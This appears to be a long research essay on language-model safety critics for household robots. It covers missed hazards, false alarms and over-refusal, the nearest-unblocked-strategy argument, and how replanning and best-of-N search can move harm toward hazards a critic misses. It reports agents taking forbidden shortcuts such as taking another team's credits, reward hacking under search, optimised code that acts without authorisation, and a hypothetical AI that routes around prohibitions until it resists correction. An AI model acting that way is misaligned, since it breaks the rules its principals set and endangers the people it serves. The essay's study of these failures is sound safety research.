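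The scoring rules partly create this apparent cluster. Pu and colleagues count an overlooked object as a visual error only when the danger is visible or physical, and a failure of reasoning only when the danger is hidden, so reasoning failures could not have appeared anywhere else. They also report that their own monitor, which pairs a fast model with a slower one for doubtful cases, had no reasoning failures. Yet it raised no alarm in 13% of the videos, so the error categories evidently don't cover every failure.

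The visual errors are more informative because they show models missing visible dangers. GPT-5.1 had a 48% rate of visual omissions on minor hazards, where the signs of danger are harder to see. If misses generally cluster among minor hazards, the harm that gets past a critic would be less serious than the number of misses suggests. A smaller Qwen3 model overlooked the key object in 35.8% of videos in what seems to be the category for cuts, although the paper numbers its categories inconsistently. Cuts are among the dangers that models in the EMBGuard study tended to favour. So one model may miss a type of hazard that another model detects, or that the same model would detect in different images.

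Missed hazards cluster much more sharply when the critic's input leaves out whatever makes the action dangerous. Karne and Balaji's guards missed nearly all the harm that requests only implied, and RoboGuard allowed every simulated task that lacked a necessary fact or left a danger behind for someone else. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their critic can't detect a lit stove outside the camera's view. Lu and colleagues point out that HomeGuard deals with static hazards and would need video to handle moving people. Gaps like these are stable because they follow from what the critic receives, and a planner's next plan can include a hazard the critic misses as easily as its last plan could.

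### Too many alarms, or too few

Some of these results suggest that false alarms are a greater concern than missed hazards. The models with the highest detection rates flag almost everything, and a robot that refuses to act can't shift harm to other hazards. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model checking actions against written rules flagged cutting a banana because it classified the banana as a fragile item. Pu and colleagues argue that frequent false stops make the most sensitive monitors impractical. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94% of their videos, but in 67% it did so before the robot had made any move towards the danger. Its warning came in the ideal window in only 15% of the videos.

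These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Every video in HomeSafe-Bench ends in danger or contains a hidden danger, so the figures count premature alarms, not alarms about harmless behaviour. The annotators also differed by about a second on average over when the dangerous movement began, so some of the warnings counted as premature are debatable. But Gemini-2.5-Pro's results on the EMBGuard photographs show that a critic can block far more harmless actions than harmful ones.

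However, obstruction and blind spots are closely connected. Choi and colleagues also had models review individual steps in 59 simulated IS-Bench tasks, each with one risky step. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the share of safe steps each model correctly passed.

| Model | Risky steps flagged | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.2% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.8% | 34.0% |
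| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.1 raised half as many false alarms as Gemini-2.5-Pro but missed three times as many dangerous steps. A builder who finds the false-alarm rate in the table's first row intolerable, as most customers would, can choose a critic lower in the table and accept more misses. Anthropic made the same kind of trade with the second step of Claude Code's classifier. An over-cautious critic's benchmark results are therefore a poor guide to how the critics people use will perform.

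Better training can improve both rates together, as it did for HomeGuard. Lu and colleagues present the reduction in "oversafety" as one of HomeGuard's main achievements. Until critics can distinguish hazards from safe situations that well in unfamiliar scenes, false alarms will also keep making planners write new plans, each of which could introduce a danger.

### When the planner and the critic share a blind spot

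Researchers choose the dangers in a benchmark, but in use a critic sees the dangers that a planner failed to avoid. The critic could therefore detect a much smaller share of dangers in use than on the benchmark if both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a planner and a critic would both recognise the same 90 of 100 possible dangers in a kitchen. The critic detects 90% of the dangers in a benchmark that covers all 100. But if the planner avoids every danger it recognises, its harmful plans all involve the other ten, and the critic catches none of them.

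Studies of language models on text tasks give some reason to expect such overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Pairs agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, or when both models were more accurate. Choosing a critic from another company should therefore help, but the advantage may shrink as models improve.

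A critic of a different type may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, on grading text. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they were given more computation. The paper does not establish the cause, which may be shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. In the last two cases, some of the shared errors may not be errors.

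There is little evidence about robots. EMBGuard's photographs, HomeSafe-Bench and ASIMOV mainly test models one at a time, so they can't show whether a critic misses the particular dangers in a planner's proposals. Jindal and colleagues give one suggestive example, in which they showed models an object and explained that the robot's simple clamp could not lift anything that would swing round because its weight was off-centre. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which come from three different companies, all chose an unsafe place to grip it. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such agreement is.

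Even a critic identical to the planner can be useful, because a model can overlook hazards that it is able to recognise. GPT-4o produced fewer unsafe completions on IS-Bench once it had to list the dangers first, which suggests that it had been overlooking hazards of this kind. A second copy of the model, used only to check for danger, could catch those oversights. It would be much less help with hazards that the model can't recognise even when checking for them. The easiest way to find out how many of the hazards missed by a particular planner and critic are of each kind is to have people label a sample of the planner's own harmful plans, and then compare the detection rates of a critic from the same model family and one from another.

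## What replaces a blocked plan

When a critic blocks a dangerous plan and the robot tries again, the household's safety depends on the plan that finally passes. That plan may be harmless or may closely resemble the blocked one, depending partly on how the system produces it.

The best-known argument for expecting a close relative comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, in Arbital's entry on the nearest unblocked strategy.

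### A story about successive prohibitions

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it has more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for giving anyone heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans to invent a new one. When they prohibit it from forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and seems safe. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds a way to alter people's brains so that they produce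 extreme levels of natural opiates, which nobody has penalised.

Each penalty removes some options, and the AI in this story takes the best of those that remain, without needing any wish to defy its programmers. Heroin ranked highly because of its effect on happiness as the AI measures it, so the next option tends to have the same effect and the same drawbacks. Yudkowsky points out that, similarly, when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, people often switch to a close variant that is technically legal.

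Two of Yudkowsky's preconditions, mentioned earlier, are a search and a rich domain. Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works almost like it. The third precondition is that the designers lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess doesn't meet this one. Good chess moves are hard to define, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play.

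Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should choose from a conservative list of approved strategies, rather than from everything that isn't blacklisted. A critic that blocks whatever looks dangerous is much closer to a blacklist than to a list of approved strategies.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that these concerns seemed sensible, but he read them as an argument against building that sort of AI at all. He thought a design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons. He doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because that approach looked doomed. He wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

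Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced AIs will choose actions for their consequences, or otherwise maximise something over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected them to. He guessed that Christiano didn't, because of approval agents, a proposed kind of AI that takes the actions its overseer would approve of instead of pursuing its own goal. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would turn out to maximise something too, once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

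A robot with a critic doesn't fully fit either man's account. Its builders have combined a model that plans how to fulfil a request with a second model that rules out bad plans, which resembles the arrangement Christiano thought nobody would choose for an advanced AI. But the planner is a language model trained largely on human writing, and it mostly proposes ordinary ways of doing chores, so it may not be maximising anything.

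### Which preconditions a household robot meets

A home is complex mainly because its objects can be arranged in so many ways. The simulator Choi and colleagues used gives a robot only 17 kinds of action, such as opening, wiping and pouring, so someone could list every step available in a given room. But whether wiping a sink is safe depends on whether an electric blender is in it, and nobody could list every arrangement of objects and every sequence of steps.

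Homes also lack a complete specification of what matters. Software can check whether the soup is hot and on the table, but no checklist covers everything that must not happen in the process.

It is harder to say whether the planner is searching. Some planners search by design. *Sequential Discrete Action Selection via Blocking Conditions and Resolutions* (2024) describes one. When the robot needs milk that it can't see, the software gathers every action that might reveal the milk, such as opening the oven, the refrigerator or the freezer, and a language model picks one. If a critic vetoed that action, the remaining candidates would all be other ways to find the milk. Other planners write a single plan, but a system that keeps requesting new plans until one passes is searching, even if its language model is not.

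Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) directly tested what language models do when a plan is blocked, though only in computer work. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the model could request an extension or, against policy, take credits from another team. Across all the tasks, the models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers made that procedure impossible to complete.

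Blocking a route therefore pushes some models towards a substitute, but in more than four-fifths of the runs with a blocked route, the model did not take one. Across all the study's conditions, two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. When a budget fell 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

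In these tasks, the agents had lost the legitimate route, and the substitute broke a stated rule. When a critic vetoes a household planner's proposal, the planner usually still has legitimate alternatives, and the main concern is a hazardous replacement that no rule forbids. A model that would refuse to take another team's credits might still propose a contaminated salad because it fails to detect the contamination.

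Yudkowsky's chess example fits this sort of ignorance better than the heroin story does. An early, bad chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. Likewise, if a planner overlooks the danger of metal and its plan to microwave a spoon is blocked, it may choose a plate with a metal rim next, even without searching for a loophole.

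### Stopping

If the robot drops the task, no substitute plan can cause harm, but an overly cautious robot can leave many safe tasks undone. *MADRA* (2025) reports that a planner with a safety prompt rejected 85% of unsafe instructions but also refused up to 40% of safe ones.

Many systems therefore stop only as a last resort. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a planner with a limited number of attempts at each part of a plan. If one part fails, the system revises the goal. It does not commit to a plan if the new goal is infeasible, fails a safety check or is the same as the rejected goal. A very similar goal could still count as new, and only the safety check would block it.

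Giving an agent an approved way to stop can also discourage bad substitutes. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that when the official route was blocked, the agents took forbidden shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs, but in only four when they had an approved channel for reporting the problem. Reminding the agents of the policy worked equally well.

Even if the robot stops, somebody who wants lunch may keep rewording the request until the robot accepts it, in which case the household is doing the replanning itself.

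### Drawing another plan blindly

The simplest way to replan is to ask the same planner for another draft, without telling it anything about the rejection, and repeat until the critic accepts one. This case is useful because the effect on harm follows from the critic's error rates.

Let p be the share of drafts that are harmful, d the critic's detection rate, and f its false-alarm rate. Of all drafts, a share p(1 − d) are harmful and get through, while (1 − p)(1 − f) are harmless and get through. The robot keeps drawing until one passes, so the plan it carries out is in effect a random pick from the drafts that the critic would admit. The harmful share of those plans is

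p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is below p exactly when d is greater than f. The denominator is the overall share of drafts that get through, a weighted average of 1 − d and 1 − f. If harmful drafts get through less often than harmless ones, they get through less often than the average draft, so their share falls.

Redrawing can substantially reduce the share of harmful plans even with a mediocre critic. Suppose a quarter of drafts are harmful, and a critic judges whole plans as accurately as GPT-5.1 judged single steps in the test on simulated chores. Redrawing would then reduce the harmful share to about 14%. With Gemini-2.5-Pro's higher rates of detection and false alarms, the share would fall to about 8%. That more cautious critic would need nearly three drafts per task, compared with 1.6 at GPT-5.1's rates, so one effect of its false alarms would be delay.

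The total number of hazards can fall while one kind becomes more common. If a hazard makes up a share q of drafts, and the critic flags it at rate h and drafts overall at rate b, then redrawing flagged drafts changes the hazard's share to q(1 − h) / (1 − b). The share rises when the critic flags this hazard less often than it flags drafts on average (h < b).

In the household with 1,000 plans, the critic blocks 26% of all drafts but only 10% of those with unrecognised hazards. The table compares the outcomes of 1,000 tasks under different rules.

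| Outcome | No critic | Robot drops blocked plans | Robot redraws until a plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised hazard | 200 (20%) | 20 | 27 (2.7%) |
| Unrecognised hazard | 50 (5%) | 45 | 61 (6.1%) |
| Harmless plan | 750 (75%) | 675 | 912 (91.2%) |
| Task not done | 0 | 260 | 0 |

With redrawing, harmful plans fall from 25% to 8.8% of the total. Plans with recognised hazards fall by 173, but plans with unrecognised hazards rise from 50 to about 61. Those 11 extra harmful plans are relocation in the strict sense, because the critic's blocking causes them. The relocation ratio is one to 16, so the critic does net harm only if unrecognised harms are, on average, more than 16 times as severe as recognised ones. That is conceivable if the critic mostly prevents scorched plates and misses poisonings.

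The number 16 comes from the planner. Of the 800 drafts without a recognised hazard, 50 (one in 16) carry an unrecognised one. The critic flags these 50 no more often than harmless drafts, so when redrawing removes a recognised hazard, the replacement plan has a one in 16 chance of carrying an unrecognised one. Better detection of recognised hazards increases both the harm prevented and the harm moved, so the ratio of moved to prevented stays the same. To lower the ratio, a builder needs a planner that produces fewer unrecognised hazards or a critic that recognises more of them. The ratio rises if the critic flags those hazards less often than harmless plans, and would be about one to ten if it never flagged them.

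False alarms also add some harm. In this example, the critic blocks 75 harmless drafts, and their replacements are harmful 8.8% of the time, the same rate as for any other plan that gets through. About seven tasks that started with a harmless draft therefore end with a harmful plan.

All of this assumes that each draft is independent of the last and that every task has the same mix of harmful and harmless drafts. The first assumption is doubtful because language models often repeat themselves. If the planner keeps producing nearly the same plan and the critic gives the same verdict each time, redrawing mostly adds delay. But a dangerous plan can eventually get through by repetition if the critic's verdict on the same plan varies from one reading to the next.

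The assumption about the mix matters more, because some tasks have no safe plan. Suppose that all the harmful drafts belong to 250 such tasks, with four in five drafts carrying a recognised hazard and the rest an unrecognised one. The other 750 tasks always produce harmless plans. A test with one draft per task would give the same expected figures as before for both the planner and the critic. But if the robot redraws until something passes, all 250 dangerous tasks end in a harmful plan:

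| Rule on the 250 tasks with no safe plan | Recognised hazard | Unrecognised hazard | Task not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Stop after one rejection | 20 | 45 | 185 |
| Allow three drafts in total | 46 | 103 | 101 |
| Redraw without limit | 77 | 173 | 0 |

Unlimited redrawing prevents no harm here because an unrecognised hazard replaces every recognised one that is removed, a relocation ratio of one to one. The critic therefore increases total harm if unrecognised harms are even slightly more severe than recognised ones. A limit of three drafts prevents 101 harmful plans but still doubles the number with unrecognised hazards.

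Real households presumably fall somewhere between these two examples, and we can't tell where from a critic's detection and false-alarm rates. Repeated rejections are a better clue. In the second example, two rejections in a row would occur on about 137 of the 250 dangerous tasks and on only seven or eight of the 750 harmless ones. A robot that stopped or asked a person at that point would lose few useful tasks.

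In both examples the robot carries out the first draft that passes. If it instead chose the best-scoring draft from several that pass, the calculation would change again.

### Making the smallest repair that passes

A builder may prefer to repair the blocked plan and keep the parts that were fine, as RoboGuard is meant to do. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* applies a similar rule to requests. If several parts are acceptable alone but dangerous together, the system removes as few as it can to break up the dangerous combination, so the user still gets most of what they asked for.

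A small change to the plan is often the right repair. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a robot is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. The remedy is to move the blender out first, which removes the danger, and then wipe the sink as planned.

The smallest change to a blocked plan that the critic will accept is, almost by definition, the nearest unblocked strategy. The system produces it directly, whether or not the planner is searching. Suppose a critic blocks a plan to heat soup in a steel bowl. The smallest edit is to swap the bowl for another container. A ceramic bowl would be fine, but a sealed plastic tub could burst. If the critic detects metal but not pressure, it will accept either container.

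A version of this problem arises in systems that learn to control movement by trial and error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods for keeping such systems safe, discusses one that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The replacement lies on the border of the safe set, where a small numerical error can make it unsafe. The survey suggests aiming some distance inside the border. In its benchmarks, a method that substituted a different action performed better than one that made the smallest correction.

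Those methods start from a mathematically verified border, which a language-model critic lacks. There is also no standard way to measure how far a plan is from danger. A builder could approximate a safety margin by asking for a repair that also passes a stricter critic, or by requiring the planner to remove the dangerous object.

The amount of harm that small repairs shift to unrecognised hazards depends on how often they introduce one. Blind redrawing introduced about one unrecognised hazard for every 16 recognised hazards it removed, so the critic would do net damage only if unrecognised harms were more than about 16 times as severe as recognised ones. If repairs introduced one for every four, that threshold would fall to about four times. A system that repairs plans therefore needs its own test, even if its critic has already done well in a system that redraws them.

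### Planning again with an explanation

Newer systems often give the planner the critic's reason for rejecting its plan. *SafeBranch* does this only while collecting training data, and adds an instruction to re-examine the scene. The finished planner runs without a critic.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, measured the effect of explaining to a planner why its plan was blocked. Their system, VIRF, checks plans with logic software instead of a second language model. It simulates each step and tests the resulting state of the home against 114 formal rules. When it finds a violation, it reports the causes to the planner, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so there may be sparks. If a fact is missing, it asks the user. If the planner can't find a safe plan within a set number of attempts, VIRF rejects the task.

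The researchers compared VIRF with a version of it that rejected plans without explanation and with planners that had no checker. The figures are percentages on SafeAgentBench.

| System | Hazardous actions | Task completion | Safe tasks refused | Unsafe tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 | 32.7 |
| Planner given the rules in advance | 0.9 | 70.5 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
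| Rejection without explanation | 0.0 | 63.4 | 33.0 | 15.9 |
| Rejection with explanation | 0.0 | 77.3 | 20.2 | 12.1 |

Both versions of the checker eliminated the hazardous actions that the researchers counted, so the explanation improved task completion rather than safety. Without the explanation, the planner abandoned a third of the safe tasks. Because it often gave up instead of offering another typical plan, a bare rejection was less like a blind redraw than the formula assumes. Giving up would reduce relocation but increase refusals.

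The 0% figure doesn't rule out the possibility that harm moved to other hazards. Wu and colleagues point out that SafeAgentBench's kitchen tasks contain no food-safety or chemical hazards, so if a planner had abandoned the metal pot and contaminated the salad, the score would not have counted the contamination. VIRF also failed to refuse 12.1% of inherently unsafe tasks. It may have found harmless ways to do part of these tasks, or done something that the count of hazardous actions didn't cover.

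The result also depends on good rules and accurate descriptions of each scene. The rate of hazardous actions was 11.0% with only the 92 rules the team drew from safety documents, almost as high as with no checker, and 1.0% with only the rules the team wrote by hand. The main tests used scene descriptions that a person had corrected, whereas the team's own vision system was 76.3% accurate. Wu and colleagues warn that the system can't protect against risks its rules don't cover.

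A language-model critic can also be wrong about why a plan is dangerous. Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated household tasks, each with one risky step. They showed warnings from several critics to three planners (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-32B). Each warning named a type of risk, such as electrical, and a specific hazard, such as a blender in the sink. The researchers checked whether the planner's next action matched a remedy that people had written beforehand.

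| What the critic got right | Planner chose the expected remedy |
|---|---|
| Both the type of risk and the hazard | 90.4% |
| The hazard only | 78.5% |
| The type of risk only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

Naming the hazard evidently helps the planner more than naming the type of risk. A planner that is told there is a blender in the sink can usually work out what to do, even if the critic mislabels it as a slipping risk. If it is told only that there is an electrical risk, it has to find the source itself.

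The researchers grouped the cases by whether the critic was right, instead of randomly assigning correct and incorrect warnings to planners. Critics are more likely to be right about obvious hazards, which planners would also handle better without help, so some of the 62-point gap is probably due to easier cases. An action could also have been safe without matching the expected remedy.

Even so, the bottom rows of the table are worrying because critics' warnings so often fall into them. When critics flagged a step in this test, even the best at naming the specific hazard, GPT-5.1, was right only 35.6% of the time. GPT-5.1 was also the worst of the five critics at naming the type of risk, with 34.5% correct, while Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best, with 54.9%. If the success rates in the table applied to GPT-5.1's warnings, planners would choose the expected remedy in roughly 50 to 57% of cases,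 depending on how often a warning got both the hazard and the risk type wrong.

The graph-based planning system guards against a different failure, in which a persuasive argument makes a dangerous plan look safe. Its planner has to explain how each plan avoids harm, but the judge never sees the explanation. The planner still receives the judge's feedback, which it needs to identify what was wrong. But the feedback also shows the planner what the judge will accept, which may not be enough to make the plan safe.

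This is a particular problem when a critic blocks a dangerous plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the real danger is a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove, but the critic reports a fire risk from the pan. The planner turns down the heat and resubmits the plan. The critic may now approve it, and the robot goes ahead with the handle still sticking out. A benchmark that records only the first verdict would count this as a successful detection.

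## How searching among admitted plans favours the critic's mistakes

So far the robot has carried out the first plan that passed the critic. Many systems instead generate several candidates and pick the best. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, describes robots that do this with short movements, scoring several possible actions and carrying out the one with the highest score. A household planner could likewise write 20 complete plans for making lunch, discard those the critic rejects, and choose the quickest of the rest.

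When the search picks the highest-scoring plan that the critic admits, a hazardous plan's score matters as well as how often such plans occur. For example, if quicker lunches score higher, a plan that saves time by cutting salad with an unwashed knife used on raw chicken can outscore every safe plan on the list, provided the critic admits it. A longer list is also more likely to contain such a plan.

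### Filtering first, then ranking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyse this arrangement for language models that answer questions in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Their system draws N candidate answers, discards any that a safety model rejects, and returns the one that scores highest on a second model trained to judge quality. If no answer passes, it returns nothing. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. Despite the name, this can happen when nobody is trying to defeat the filter and the model that writes the answers has no information about it.

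The problem has two parts, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of admitted plans that are harmful. In the household with 1,000 plans, it is 8.8%, so a robot that picked an admitted plan at random would cause harm at that rate. Amplification is any further increase in the harm rate from picking the highest-scoring admitted plan instead. If that plan were harmful in 30% of tasks, amplification would account for about 21 of those percentage points.

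### Why the number of candidates matters

To calculate the risk, pick any score as a bar. Let s be the probability that a single draw is safe, admitted and above the bar, and let u be the probability that it is unsafe, admitted and above the bar. The system is certain to return an unsafe candidate if at least one unsafe candidate clears the bar and no safe one does. It is certain to return a safe one in the opposite case. With N independent draws, the probability of an unsafe choice therefore lies between these limits:

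(1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N ≤ P(unsafe choice) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − s − u)^N

The limits hold for any threshold, and the threshold can differ for each side, so choosing the most informative thresholds gives the narrowest range.

Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every possible safe answer. If the system picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes, one such draw among the N candidates is enough to make its choice unsafe. The probability of an unsafe choice is therefore at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% with ten candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. The filter's error rate per candidate stays the same, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one of these errors.

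Unsafe candidates don't have to beat every safe one for this to happen. Wachi and colleagues prove that an unsafe choice becomes certain as N grows if the bar can rise with N so that the expected number of safe candidates above it (N × s) falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones (N × u) grows without limit. The unsafe admitted candidates then have the heavier upper tail of scores. They may be rare and mostly score badly, but they account for nearly all of the highest scores.

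A filter's average accuracy therefore can't rule out the problem. However small the share of unsafe candidates among those admitted, a large enough search will find them if they score best. If the share is 0.1%, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of an unsafe choice, and at 0.01% it takes about 30,000. For any fixed number of candidates, a better critic lowers that chance. With a 0.1% share, a robot that compares 20 plans would make an unsafe choice only about 2% of the time.

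### A toy problem and a test with language models

Wachi and colleagues illustrate the tail condition with an artificial problem. Each candidate drawn has a 39% chance of being safe and admitted, a 1% chance of being unsafe and admitted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. Among admitted candidates, the safe ones have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The score is the true quality plus a random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. About one in 18 of the unsafe admitted candidates scores above 1.8, but a safe one almost never does, because that would take an error of five standard deviations.

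With a single draw, 2.3% of the candidates that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, the system chose an unsafe candidate 99.96% of the time, and the average true quality of its choices fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Under the same settings, it would choose an unsafe candidate about 2% of the time with ten candidates, 14% with 100 and 69% with 1,000, so comparing only ten would barely change the risk.

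In the control runs where the score's error was equally small for safe and unsafe candidates, unsafe choices disappeared by the time the search reached 32 candidates, because the score then favoured the better, safe ones. Choosing at random among the admitted candidates kept the unsafe rate near its starting level, however many there were. A large search was therefore harmful here only when the score greatly overrated some of the unsafe candidates the filter had admitted.

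For a more realistic test, the researchers took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 256 responses to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses. A reward model, Beaver, ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench project judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. The researchers then repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma.

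The table gives unsafe choices as percentages of the cases in which at least one response passed the filter. The last two columns split the result for 256 candidates by cause; small differences are due to rounding.

| Filter and score | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe response had passed | An unsafe response outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
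| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With 256 candidates, a safe response was nearly always available, so most of the unsafe choices happened because an unsafe response scored higher. The first two rows use the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels, and changing only the score turned a rise in unsafe choices into a fall. Searching among admitted candidates increases harm only when the harmful ones that the filter missed score higher. If harmless candidates score higher, a longer search makes up for some of the filter's mistakes.

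Wachi and colleagues don't explain why the two reward models rank the responses so differently. One plausible reason is that every prompt asks for something harmful, so a response that complies can look more helpful than a refusal. A score that weights compliance heavily would then favour unsafe responses.

The increase under Beaver is modest, about four percentage points after a large search on prompts chosen to cause trouble. Some of the choices counted as unsafe may be disagreements between two fallible classifiers. However, the percentages leave out prompts for which no candidate passed the filter. With ShieldGemma, this happened for 14.2% of prompts when there was one candidate and 1.3% when there were 256. As a share of all prompts, unsafe responses therefore rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%, a larger rise than the table shows.

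### Whether the critic or the search is to blame

An unsafe choice among admitted plans may have little to do with the critic. Testing this requires running the same search with the critic switched off. The experiment with harmful prompts used a filter under every selection rule, so it measures how much selection amplifies the filter's mistakes, but not whether the filter moves harm to hazards it does not flag.

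In the household example, 20% of the planner's proposed plans carry recognised hazards and 5% carry unrecognised ones. The critic blocks 90% of plans with recognised hazards and 10% of all others. Suppose the robot generates several candidate plans for each task and picks the fastest, and every hazardous plan is a shortcut, faster than every harmless plan. Suppose also that the speeds of plans with recognised and unrecognised hazards have the same average and spread. The table shows how many harmful plans the robot would carry out in 1,000 tasks.

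| Candidates per task | Recognised, no critic | Recognised, with critic | Unrecognised, no critic | Unrecognised, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 755 | 151 | 189 | 339 |
| 30 | 800 | 267 | 200 | 600 |
| 100 | 800 | 307 | 200 | 691 |

When the critic removes the shortcuts it recognises, the search finds another. With ten candidates, the critic prevents 604 harmful plans of the recognised kind and adds 150 of the unrecognised kind, a relocation ratio of about one to four, compared with one to 16 for blind redrawing. With 100 candidates the ratio is almost one to one, and nearly every task ends in a harmful plan with or without the critic.

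The result is very different if only the unrecognised hazards save time. With ten candidates, the robot would then carry out about 401 plans with unrecognised hazards if it had no critic, and about 369 if it had one. Search greatly increases the harm in both cases, but the critic slightly reduces it and moves none of it to unrecognised hazards. An auditor who looked only at the admitted plans would see the large increase and might wrongly blame the critic.

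If speed is unrelated to danger, the search doesn't affect harm, and the robot ends up with the same mix of safe and dangerous plans as under blind redrawing. The search relocates harm only if plans with recognised hazards and plans with unrecognised hazards both tend to score well, so that when one kind is blocked, the search selects the other.

### When a robot's score would favour missed hazards

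The experiment above used text responses and independent draws, not household plans, so what follows is inference. Many safety precautions take time or extra steps. A robot has to wash the knife between the chicken and the salad, let the pan cool before moving it, or take the blender out of the sink before wiping. A score that rewards short plans penalises each of these steps unless it also gives credit for the danger they remove. Its designer can only include that credit for dangers they thought of, and the critic often flags those too.

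Movement involves the same trade-off. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot should pass a child more slowly and at a greater distance than it passes a bin, even if neither route causes a collision. Careful passes take longer, so treating every obstacle like a child would waste time. For the same reason, a score based on arrival time and collisions would rank a fast, close pass above a careful one unless the robot hit somebody.

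Tests of planners also suggest that attention to safety can reduce task completion. GPT-4o completed far fewer IS-Bench tasks when it had to list the dangers first, so ranking plans by completion alone would have favoured the less careful version. Gemini-2.5-Pro's completion rate fell less, which suggests that the reduction needn't be so large.

A software experiment shows how optimising for efficiency can create a hidden hazard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check for permission before acting, to make them use fewer resources. Some rewritten programs saved the result of one check and reused it, and these passed all the initial tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could lapse without the saved result changing. In 22 of 24 cases, programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol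 acted without authorisation, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct. Programs rewritten by another model, Qwen3 Coder, also remained correct, so making a program more efficient doesn't always make it less safe.

A task score would penalise some hazards. Carrying a glass too fast may break it, and a broken glass usually means a failed task, so a score that predicts outcomes well would favour a slower plan. Other hazards have no obvious connection with the score. For example, putting a plate with a metal rim in the microwave takes no longer than putting in a plain one. Among missed hazards, search is most likely to favour those whose damage comes after the task has ended or affects something the score doesn't count. Contaminated food is one example, since people fall ill long after lunch is served.

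A score can reflect any of these patterns, and its average doesn't show which. The search picks from the highest-scoring admitted plans, so a builder who wants to know whether it favours harmful plans has to look at those. A score that penalises most hazardous plans can still rank a few of them first.

### What happened when robots searched

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest robot test. A model called π0.5, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, controlled a simulated arm. At each decision, a checker, itself a simulator, predicted the results of up to 75 candidate movements and scored each for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the checker inaccurate, either by adding random errors of around 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making its simulated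 arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They then measured the actual effects with an accurate simulator.

Across 60 test cases, the arm broke a safety rule in 10.3% of runs when it carried out the model's first proposal. When it chose among 75 candidates with an inaccurate checker, the rate was 9.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. With an accurate checker, it was 4.5%. The inaccurate checker's errors removed most of the safety benefit of searching, but on average they didn't make the arm more dangerous than it was without a search.

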